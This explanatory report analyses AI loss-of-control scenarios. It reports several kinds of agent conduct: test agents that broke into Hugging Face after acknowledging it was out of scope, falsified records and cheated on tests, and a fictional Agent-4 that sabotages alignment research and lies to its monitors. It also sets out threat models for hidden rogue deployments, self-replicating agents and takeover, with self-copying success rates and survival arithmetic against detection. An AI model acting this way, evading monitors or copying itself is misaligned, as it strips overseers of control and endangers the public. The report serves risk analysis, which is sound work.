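METR's *Frontier Risk Report* counts 44 incidents, but that total depends on how thoroughly developers search and how much they disclose. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It found a fourth only after coming across transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This suggests severe incidents were rare at Anthropic, but it doesn't show how often agents would behave this way given the opportunity.

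### Accident, warning or step towards takeover

People who accept the same facts about the Hugging Face attack interpret them differently. The technology site Techdirt attributes the attack to over-eager task completion and poor security. The evidence for poor security is strong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Agents had begun leaving one another messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop.

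OpenAI also hadn't applied its usual monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. When OpenAI later ran a similar test with the instructions and software of its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure was in some cases more than 100 times lower. This suggests that ordinary users face much less risk, although the test covered a situation OpenAI already knew to look for.

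Poor security explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them tried to, or why they continued after writing that they shouldn't. Nearly all the agents were trying to pass a test, so "over-eager" is a fair description of their motive, but an employee who broke into another company to improve a test result would still have done something seriously wrong. OpenAI itself calls the behaviour misaligned, though it describes the circumstances as an "outlier scenario". The combination of impossible tasks, long runs and contact with other agents was unusual, but all three are likely to become common as companies delegate more work to agents.

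The UN's scientific panel on AI, in a September brief, treated the incident as a warning of lost control. OpenAI similarly calls it a "warning shot". The best evidence for this reading is how long the agents acted without their operator understanding what was happening. Eleven days passed between the first message on the main board and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate, and it was Hugging Face, the victim, that shut the agents out of its systems. But OpenAI could end the runs once it understood the problem, so it did not lose control in the sense of having no clear way to regain it.

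Writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, Cotra judged the incident more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which she thinks could begin with agents establishing themselves inside an AI company. She cites the number of agents, their cooperation, the length of their projects and their efforts to falsify records. The incident was larger in scale than the older cases, which typically involved one agent changing a test or finding an answer file.

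Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The agents' behavior also lacked some important features of a takeover. They weren't trying to gain lasting power over people, and Cotra acknowledges that they made little effort to hide from them. After their access ended, some waited for it to return. But she worries that they could have used similar methods against human investigators if deceiving people had seemed useful for their goal.

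The dispute extends to the word "rogue". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the attack a "rogue AI incident", while Willison calls it an "accidental attack". "Rogue" fits the agents that recognised the attack as out of scope and continued, because they knowingly acted against their operators' wishes. "Accidental" better describes OpenAI's part. "Rogue" fits Opus 4.7 less well, because it assumed it had permission. Mythos 5's malicious package is a borderline case, because the model kept writing that nothing around it was real.

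## Scenario: agents take hold inside an AI company

Cotra's path from the Hugging Face attack to a full takeover starts with a rogue deployment, a group of AI agents running without their operator's knowledge or permission. She imagines it inside an AI company, which has the most capable models, the computers to run them and the means to train new ones. Her path, which she set out in August 2026, breaks down into six steps:

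1. Agents start a rogue deployment inside the company and keep it hidden.
2. They draw in later, more capable models.
3. The company hands over more of its research and operations to AI.
4. The agents come to shape their successors and the systems that monitor them.
5. Governments and armies grow dependent on the same AI.
6. The agents can then seize hard power, meaning the ability to coerce people by force.

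Cotra thought leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She called the later steps plausible but gave no dates for them.

### A hidden foothold

The most direct evidence on the first step is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which predates the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the likely robustness of such a deployment to increase substantially within months.

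The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

The July incident showed that agents can organise for days without their operator understanding what is happening. It is weaker evidence of a motive to stay hidden, because those agents were trying to pass a test, and an agent's interest in its own test ends with its run. A lasting deployment needs a goal that persists across runs.

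Loyalty to the group is the nearest thing to such a goal in the transcripts. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra describes an agent that had promised to risk its own task for an experiment, then asked for two more hours. When a coordinator pressed it to keep its promise, the agent gave in, reasoning that the result had "high value to many". Cotra thinks another jump of the same size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to work hard at keeping a deployment alive. She is extrapolating from one unusual incident, but the worry is reasonable.

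Detection is the most obvious way to stop this step, and small differences in monitoring have large effects over time. If a company has a 2 per cent chance of noticing the deployment on any given day, the deployment has about a 3 per cent chance (0.98¹⁸⁰) of surviving for 180 days. If the daily chance is 0.2 per cent, the deployment has a 70 per cent chance of surviving that long. This calculation is too favourable to the company because it assumes that the daily chance stays the same, whereas a deployment that has gone unnoticed for a month is probably one that the monitors are bad at finding.

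The agents become harder to hide as their number grows. Each additional agent could make a mistake that gives them away, and each needs computing power, which is scarce enough at AI companies that staff have a commercial reason to check what is using it. Ten agents might use too little to be noticed in the accounts. A deployment large enough to do serious research would be much more conspicuous, unless it did that research as part of its assigned work.

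### Later models join in

To survive the arrival of a new model, the agents would have to recruit it or keep it from exposing them. Recruiting it would require a way to pass on their plans and some reason for the new model to join.

Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Cotra, citing OpenAI's report, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents running on a different model found the first group's messages on 19 July and built on them, completing a cheating project that the first group hadn't been seen to finish. The knowledge passed from one model to another as text, without retraining. However, both groups were apparently trying to get a passing score on the same kind of test. A new model with different work would have less reason to join in, and might tell somebody.

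Suppose each invited agent has a 1 per cent chance of alerting a person. If the agents decide independently, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one of 500 will do so. But copies of the same model tend to reason alike, and no agent is known to have alerted anyone in July. One loyal monitor that reasons differently could therefore add more protection than hundreds of extra copies of the model it watches.

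Disagreement among agents is another possible obstacle, though the July agents managed it fairly well. They put particular agents in charge of shared resources and posted risky plans for others to approve. Cotra observed that agents mostly obeyed when others told them to wait or vetoed a plan (Dwarkesh Podcast). In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that AI systems are better than people at coordinating and much faster. But nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and most had the same problem to solve. Disagreement would be harder to manage among agents with different training and conflicting tasks.

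### The company hands over its work

In the third step, the company delegates work to the agents for ordinary commercial reasons. This only requires the agents to be useful, and can happen without any hostile motive. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on delegated research show both companies moving this way, though people still choose the research questions.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how the handover might feel to staff at OpenBrain, a fictional company. Its researchers wake up each morning to another week of progress, most of it made by AI. When they propose an experiment, the AI often replies that it tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. Some staff don't realise that they no longer contribute, and they slow the work down by micromanaging it.

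A company in this position could still switch its agents off, but its research would stop and a competitor might overtake it. Its staff would also need to have practised for such an emergency. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran two exercises about a fast-moving loss of control at a leading AI developer. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind the abilities of current and upcoming models. An exercise depends on its designers' assumptions, but OpenAI's slow response in July was consistent with this finding.

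### An AI that designs its successor

*AI 2027* centres on how agents would shape their successors, which Cotra says little about. In its scenario, by September 2027 the company OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Algorithms improve only about 50 times faster than before, because a shortage of computing power still slows experiments.

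Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. Outside a narrow set of checkable cases, the training could not distinguish honest claims from claims that merely looked honest. Agent-4 therefore wants to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and treats its developer's rules much as a profit-seeking chief executive treats regulations.

Agent-4 doesn't need to leave the company's computers. If it keeps looking trustworthy, OpenBrain will let it design the next model, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to give Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

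Agent-4 would need extraordinary ability to do this. It has to align its successor with its own goals, since a successor with the wrong goals could be as dangerous to it as Agent-4 is to people. It also has to hide its purpose from its monitors. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could succeed where people failed because it has hundreds of thousands of fast researchers, while OpenBrain has about ten human alignment specialists and an older model they can't fully trust. But an AI that doubted it could control its successor would have a reason to slow the work down.

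In *AI 2027*, the older model and tools for inspecting Agent-4's internal activity both find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has two endings from this point.

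In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 as planned. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory between Agent-4's copies and questions isolated copies about their earlier research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they tell contradictory lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement is easier to understand but speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The vote was close because gaining control meant slowing down research.

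The 2026 evidence on this step is mixed. The late version of o3 broke promises to please a grader, and it had acquired its priorities much as Agent-4 does. But when Google's Gemini models had opportunities for unauthorised action in their tests, they took none unless prompted to. No model in either experiment was asked to design its successor, which takes far more planning than breaking a promise.

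### Dependence and hard power

Agent-5's most important skill once OpenBrain deploys it is winning people's trust. Within weeks, powerful members of Congress, officials and military leaders are consulting it, many of them for hours a day. It could attempt an open coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it mostly follows the rules and slants its advice. *AI 2027* identifies December 2027 as probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Almost nobody in the story notices, because the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier.

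Agent-5 gains hard power later, by convincing the American military that China is building terrifying AI weapons. The Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing, and both governments let AI direct factories and weapons programmes. In 2029 they agree to replace their systems with a jointly designed AI that is supposed to serve both countries, but the agreement is a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030 the joint AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

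These last steps have the least support in the evidence from 2026. The July agents showed skill at hacking and at organising one another, which is very different from guiding a government for years. A government could also protect itself in ways the scenario barely covers. It could buy AI from several developers, keep people trained to do essential work and regularly test whether its armed forces can operate with the AI switched off. These measures would all cost money and slow the government down, so one that believed it was in an arms race might abandon them.

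### How the expected dates changed

Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario in April 2025. They later added a note explaining that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. A median estimate is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened.

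*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo provisionally raised that figure to 75 per cent in July. Their forecast dates nevertheless moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would value above its entire human software engineering staff from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in August.

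On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a large revision to their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had thought there was only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

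Their main reason was METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The contribution of AI alone would then be

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given it less than a 4 per cent chance. A forecast that moves this far on one report could move back. METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, which by the same calculation would put AI's contribution at only 1.24. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so their conclusion doesn't depend on a single model.

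The revision concerns when an AI like Agent-4 could exist. It leaves less time to improve the monitoring on which the first four steps depend, but it is not evidence that such an AI would be misaligned or that its developer would fail to notice.

### Losing control without a break-in

People could also lose control without a hidden deployment or a plot. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, described one way in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error is much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than at achieving what people actually want, such as less crime. AI widens this gap because it can search through far more strategies, including ones that just discourage people from reporting crimes.

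At first, people notice such failures and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complicated, people need AI to find the failures, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Companies make record profits, increasingly by manipulating customers, and advisers persuade investors that their money is having an effect. People do get richer for a while, so experts can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong.

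The second half of *What failure looks like* returns to agents with goals of their own. Some AI systems may come to seek influence. These would do well in training because behaving well is a sensible way to gain influence. They would stay useful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. A war or natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures, after which the influence-seeking systems would have no reason to keep cooperating. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems.

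*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even without coordinated power-seeking by AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need human workers, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI replaces workers, wages fall and firms have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

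The same applies to governments. A state that relies on taxing wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content, but it has less reason to listen to them if its revenue comes mainly from taxes on AI profits. Voters could demand protection, but companies that gain from automation can use their growing wealth to influence voters and politicians. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these pressures reinforce one another, so resisting them in one area isn't enough.

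People might not feel poorer while this happens. Suppose workers receive 60 from an economy of 100. If the economy grows tenfold and their share falls to 10 per cent, they receive 100. Their income has risen by two thirds, but they now have only a tenth of the spending power. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

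Loyal AI might defeat a hidden deployment, but it offers little protection here, because an AI that faithfully serves a company's owners will help them replace staff if that raises profits. A decision to keep people in important roles, or to give them a secure share of the income, would help if competitors and rival states also accepted it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

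*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The criticism is partly right, since a recession, a war or public opposition could interrupt progress and give institutions time to adapt. But if competition then resumed on the same terms, the interruption would only have postponed the problem.

The table below compares the accounts. Cotra doesn't name a last chance of recovery, so her entry in that column is an inference from the order of her steps.

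| Account | Trigger | Speed | Must an agent deceive people? | Last chance to recover control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Agents start a hidden rogue deployment | First step possible by early 2027; no dates for the rest | Yes | Before the agents control the training of their successors |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A misaligned AI designs its successor | Months to lose control, under three years to the killing | Yes | About December 2027 |
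| *What failure looks like* | AI pursues measurable targets instead of what people want | Probably years, perhaps with a sudden collapse | Not to begin with; influence-seeking systems later do | No clear moment, but before society depends on systems whose joint failure it couldn't survive |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competition replaces people with AI | Gradual, with no dates | No | While economies and states still need human work |

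### Factories, rivals and warnings

A takeover by force needs weapons, electricity and machines that can maintain them, and factories take years to build. In *AI 2027*, AI-run industrial zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Factories worldwide installed roughly half a million industrial robots in all of 2024, so this would be more than a twentyfold increase in four years.

In the scenario, people do much of the building. Investors supply trillions of dollars, governments waive regulations, and displaced workers take highly paid construction jobs under AI direction. Agent-5 is also willing to wait, because it values certainty more than speed. Cotra's path relies even less on new factories, since armies that depend on AI already have weapons. Slow production is therefore a good objection to a sudden conquest, but a weaker one to a takeover with human help. The delay still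 gives people more time to notice, and an AI that has to wait for years must avoid serious mistakes the whole time.

Rivals could intervene too. *AI 2027* has one dominant American company, but several now compete for the lead. The forecasters acknowledged this in a second scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), in which two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. With more competitors, more AI systems could expose a plot, but each company is also under more pressure to keep going after a warning.

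In the original story, the Chinese AI does recognise what Agent-5 is doing, but it says nothing because it is also misaligned and expects to gain more from a deal. This only works if every AI that could expose the plot prefers the deal. The explanation therefore assumes that all the leading developers make the same mistake in training. That isn't far-fetched, since they use similar methods and several had similar incidents in 2026, but the large differences between their models' cheating rates suggest that similar methods don't always produce the same result.

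Governments have begun to react. On 30 September, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing entitled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). A hearing makes a government less likely to dismiss the next warning as science fiction, although it doesn't stop an agent.

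If each incident leads to better defences, companies may be well prepared by the time agents can attempt a takeover. But in *What failure looks like*, Christiano argued that a company that is good at stopping small failures may never experience a medium-sized one, and that without a clear warning people may be unwilling to pay for expensive precautions. Cotra adds that later agents could hide better than those in July, and that companies might fix the problem only superficially. In *AI 2027*, the warning is public and causes an outcry, but the committee still votes to continue because it fears losing the race.

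The Hugging Face attack was the kind of medium-sized warning that Christiano feared might never come. The public learned of it from the victim, not from OpenAI. Warnings accumulate only if people outside the company hear about them. That is least certain when agents attack the company's own systems, because there is no outside victim to report the attack.

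## Scenario: agents run outside anyone's control

In this scenario, agents run on computers that no responsible operator controls, pay their own bills and make copies of themselves. They would be harder to stop than agents that hide inside an AI company. Those agents still depend on the company's computers, so the company can stop them once it notices.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not reach this stage. The essay *on the loose*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that the models' parameters stayed on OpenAI's computers. The agents didn't copy the parameters or look for other computers to run on, so somebody could have shut them down as a last resort. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) says that AI systems have already broken into other organisations' computers and out of their own test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical,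 though perhaps near.

### Escaped, released or set up to be independent

An agent could escape its developer's control by copying its parameters to outside machines. This would be difficult for the most capable models, because their files are enormous and developers have strong commercial reasons to guard them.

A person who wants to release an agent can skip this step by downloading an open-weight model. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio considers both a malicious person who gives an AI a catastrophic goal and a reckless one whose instructions make the AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself. In his view, stated in his earlier essay, the most dangerous case is an AI whose main goal is to survive and reproduce.

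A reckless release of agents may not be far-fetched. The Hyperdimensional essay describes meetings with people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced that computation can never be unsafe. Nobody can check how serious they are, but only one of them would have to follow through.

The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose 100,000 people could release a dangerous agent, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If only 100 people had access, it would be 0.1 per cent. Bengio argues on similar grounds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost the same factor. Nobody can restrict access to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

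An agent could also become independent because its owner wanted income that needed no attention. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes systems that people might release for profit or as an open-ended experiment, and that could keep buying what they need after their owners lose interest or disappear. This could happen without anyone intending harm or the agent disobeying anyone.

### Conway, Moltbook and "sovereign agents"

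People have already tried to build agents like this. Conway, a project that appeared in early 2026, gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet and lets it rent servers and pay to use a model. An agent that runs out of money stops, and one with money to spare can start another and fund it. Conway showed that software can pay its own bills without a person approving each payment. The agent still has to earn the money, though, and a person still supplies the first deposit. If the agent rents its model from a company, that company can also cut off its access.

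Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Many of its members ran on OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and acts on its own initiative. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to check whether an AI had written a post. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents want, even though some posts, about founding a religion or talking where humans couldn't listen, looked like signs of a machine society. It is better evidence that thousands of people will connect agents to one another with very little supervision.

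*Sovereign Agents*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that such agents could lead to an irreversible loss of control. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) summarizes the claim as a warning about agents that never stop, as opposed to agents that go rogue on a task. The fullest summary is *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post in which an AI agent compares itself with the report's description.

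According to Hermes, the report calls an agent "persistent" if it runs outside human control but pursues a fixed goal that it could complete. A "sovereign" agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. At a minimum, it can keep itself running and change its own goals. A more developed one can also acquire resources, spread, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. The report classes the break-ins of summer 2026 as cases of persistent agents. It says that if sovereign agents "are not already possible, they will be soon".

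That sentence is hard to test because the abilities on the list come in degrees. By its own account, Hermes has changed its goals in a small way, by editing its job description so that a supervising program would catch it being lazy. But someone else pays for its electricity and can switch it off. An agent can therefore partly meet the definition while posing no danger, so a useful test would have to measure how long it could keep running while people tried to stop it.

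### What a copy has to earn

Software normally costs almost nothing to copy, but a capable AI model needs expensive computers to run. Hyperdimensional calls this cost the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply.

Some invented figures illustrate how the limit works. Suppose a copy earns $50 a day and pays $30 to run, so it saves $20. If a new copy costs $200 to start, ten copies can together pay for one more each day, and the population can grow by 10 per cent a day. If people shut down 12 per cent of the copies each day, it shrinks by 2 per cent a day instead. In general,

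daily growth = (e − c) / k − s

where e is what a copy earns in a day, c what it costs to run, k what a new copy costs to start, and s the share of copies that people shut down each day. Growing by 10 per cent a day, 100 copies become about 1,700 in a month. Shrinking by 2 per cent a day, they become about 55.

The next table makes each of the money figures 10 per cent worse for the agents, assuming that nobody shuts any down.

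| Change | Daily growth |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Earnings fall from $50 to $45 | 7.5% |
| Running cost rises from $30 to $33 | 8.5% |
| Start-up cost rises from $200 to $220 | 9.1% |

Earnings matter most because the agents keep only what remains after running costs. A 10 per cent fall in earnings removes a quarter of their growth, and a 40 per cent fall ends it, even if nobody finds any copies. Online marketplaces and payment companies have the most influence over earnings because they can refuse to deal with agents that have no identifiable owner. Competition would also reduce earnings. Hyperdimensional predicts that agents will bid down the price of online odd jobs until the work only just covers their costs, and that many will turn to crime because it pays better. Banks and potential victims would then have more influence over earnings than employers.

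The essay opposes a complete ban on self-sustaining agents because it would push them all into crime. It proposes permanent identifiers instead, so that lawful agents could trade while criminal ones lost access to the legitimate economy. This proposal works only if honest work pays at least as well as crime after allowing for the risk of being caught. If crime pays much better, agents that care only about surviving will choose it with or without a ban.

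Cloud companies and the police can raise the share of copies shut down, but they have to keep it high. If they removed 99 per cent of 10,000 copies in one operation and then stopped, the remaining 100, growing by 10 per cent a day, would be back to 10,000 in about seven weeks. It may also be unclear who is responsible for shutting copies down. An academic paper also called *Sovereign Agents* (2026) argues that responsibility for agents on decentralised networks is spread over so many technical layers that ordinary oversight weakens. For example, one company may have published the model and hundreds of strangers may be renting out the computers, without any of them knowing what the agent is doing.

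Agents that run on stolen computers don't need an income, so payment companies can't stop them by cutting off their money. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experimental worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. This one uses an open-weight model to plan its attacks and runs the model on the computers it has taken over, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The growth of such agents depends on how many computers they can break into and how quickly the owners remove them, so the people who repair and protect ordinary computers have the most influence over it.

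### Tests of self-copying

METR introduced "rogue replication" as a separate kind of threat in 2024. It found no decisive barrier to sufficiently capable agents multiplying on a large scale, but its analysis was hypothetical and did not test any model.

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that test the abilities an AI agent would need to run outside anyone's control. The tasks cover obtaining money, computing power and a model's parameters, then installing the model on new computers and keeping it running there. The researchers concluded that the five models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

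The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of attempts would still score above 50 per cent if the attempts are independent. An escaped agent might not get ten attempts, because a failure could expose it.

RepliBench tested each ability separately, while *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) tested several in sequence. The researchers instructed an agent to break into a second computer and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets it act. These are the results for open-weight models copying themselves, excluding runs in which the model refused.

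| Model | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

Breaking into a machine was easier than setting up a copy of the model on it. Attempts with the largest of these models most often failed after the break-in, when a second agent had to find the model's files.

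Closed models improved quickly. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 per cent. GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 did in 33 per cent of runs. These models had no access to their own parameters, so they installed a copy of Qwen. The test therefore measured their skill at installing a model on someone else's computer, and did not measure whether they could steal their own parameters from their developers. Refusals also affected the results, since GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs.

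Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of runs, its copies in 9 per cent and the copies' copies in 6 per cent, though each generation faced a different target. With one attempt at each stage, only about 1 chain in 1,000 would complete all three. But a copy that nobody shuts down can keep trying, and with a 9 per cent chance of success each time, it would need about 11 attempts on average. In a separate demonstration, a smaller model spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

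The researchers gave every target one easy weakness, left it otherwise undefended, and told the agent to copy itself. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one outside commentator described the result as "more a worm with a planner attached". That is a fair description, though ordinary worms have done a great deal of damage without a planner.

The AI-driven worm had a larger network to spread through, which was also deliberately vulnerable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises 15 seven-day experiments on this isolated network of 33 computers and other devices. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 of them and copied itself to 20.4. It also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training data ended. Familiar defences, such as installing security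 updates, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines, still stop the worm from spreading.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports the newest tests, Anthropic's experiments with cheap household devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when they had to combine them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would reach that level by the end of 2026.

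Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double within days and to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. Growth of 10 per cent a day, as in the invented example, means doubling in about a week, so defenders would have to clear about a tenth of the infected devices every day to keep the number steady. Owners of television boxes rarely update them, let alone inspect them. However, The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports objections that the experiments don't show self-replication, because they were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere.

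Uuk and colleagues, whose review predates these results, rated the evidence for autonomous replication only "speculative" because the two studies they assessed conflicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from February, judged that losing control would require an agent to combine many abilities over long periods in the real world, which systems of the time could not do. Tests since then have combined more of the steps, but none has shown agents earning enough to keep themselves running for months while people tried to remove them.

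Developers have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate on its own. Anthropic downgraded replication to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

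### From survival to catastrophe

A population of agents could survive for years and do no more harm than ordinary computer crime does. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells a story in which an AI's survival leads to human extinction. They use the story to illustrate how a takeover could happen, not to predict the details.

In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which develops aims the company didn't intend and hides them. Sable copies itself onto outside computers, where it gets money and recruits people, many of whom don't know what they are working for. It interferes with rival AI projects, then releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. As the death toll rises, governments and companies give AI more computers and laboratories in the hope of a cure, and come to rely on machines to do the work of the people they have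 lost. Sable uses these resources to become far more intelligent and build technology that can run without people, and everyone dies.

Sable's use of human helpers is one of the more believable parts of the scenario. Bengio argues that an AI without a body could manipulate or pay people, and that organised criminals might take well-paid jobs without knowing they were working for an AI. It is harder to believe that Sable would prevail against everyone else's AI between its escape and the disaster.

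An escaped system would probably be weaker than those its developer and governments run. At a hypothetical $30 a day each, 10,000 copies would cost about $110 million a year, while the largest AI companies spend tens of billions on computing. The developer also still has the original model and can train a better one. Escaped agents would find it harder to train one in secret, because training needs thousands of chips working closely together, which are much harder to hide than scattered copies. They could switch to newer open-weight models, but those might not share their goals. Unless they find a way to improve, they would fall further behind every month. Misaligned agents inside a company, by contrast, benefit from waiting, because their access grows as the company comes to rely on them.

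Bengio accepts much of this objection. He agrees that a large and varied group of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help people counter a rogue one, and he thinks society has a chance to adapt if progress is slow enough. He worries most that somebody will find an algorithmic improvement that produces a sudden, major jump in intelligence, so that no comparable AI exists. Sable's story depends on such a lead, which Sable then protects by holding back its rivals.

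Without a large lead, the argument needs a different assumption, such as that attack is much easier than defence. A weaker AI might design a disease in weeks, while stronger ones would still need months to test a vaccine, make it and persuade people to take it. This is a serious reply, but it depends on biology and public health as much as on AI, and it applies equally to human terrorists who use AI. It also doesn't explain how the weaker AI would benefit, since it would still need people for electricity and spare parts until it had built a replacement for them.

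Alternatively, the stronger systems might not defend people, because they too are misaligned or because their operators can't trust them with the job. In that case, the escaped system would add relatively little to the danger from the systems that never escaped.

Hyperdimensional considers self-sustaining agents inevitable but human extinction unlikely. These views are consistent if none of these assumptions holds. People would then live with such agents much as they live with computer viruses. That could still count as a loss of control, because nobody would have a clear way to remove them all. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, it would rate high on persistence and low on severity.

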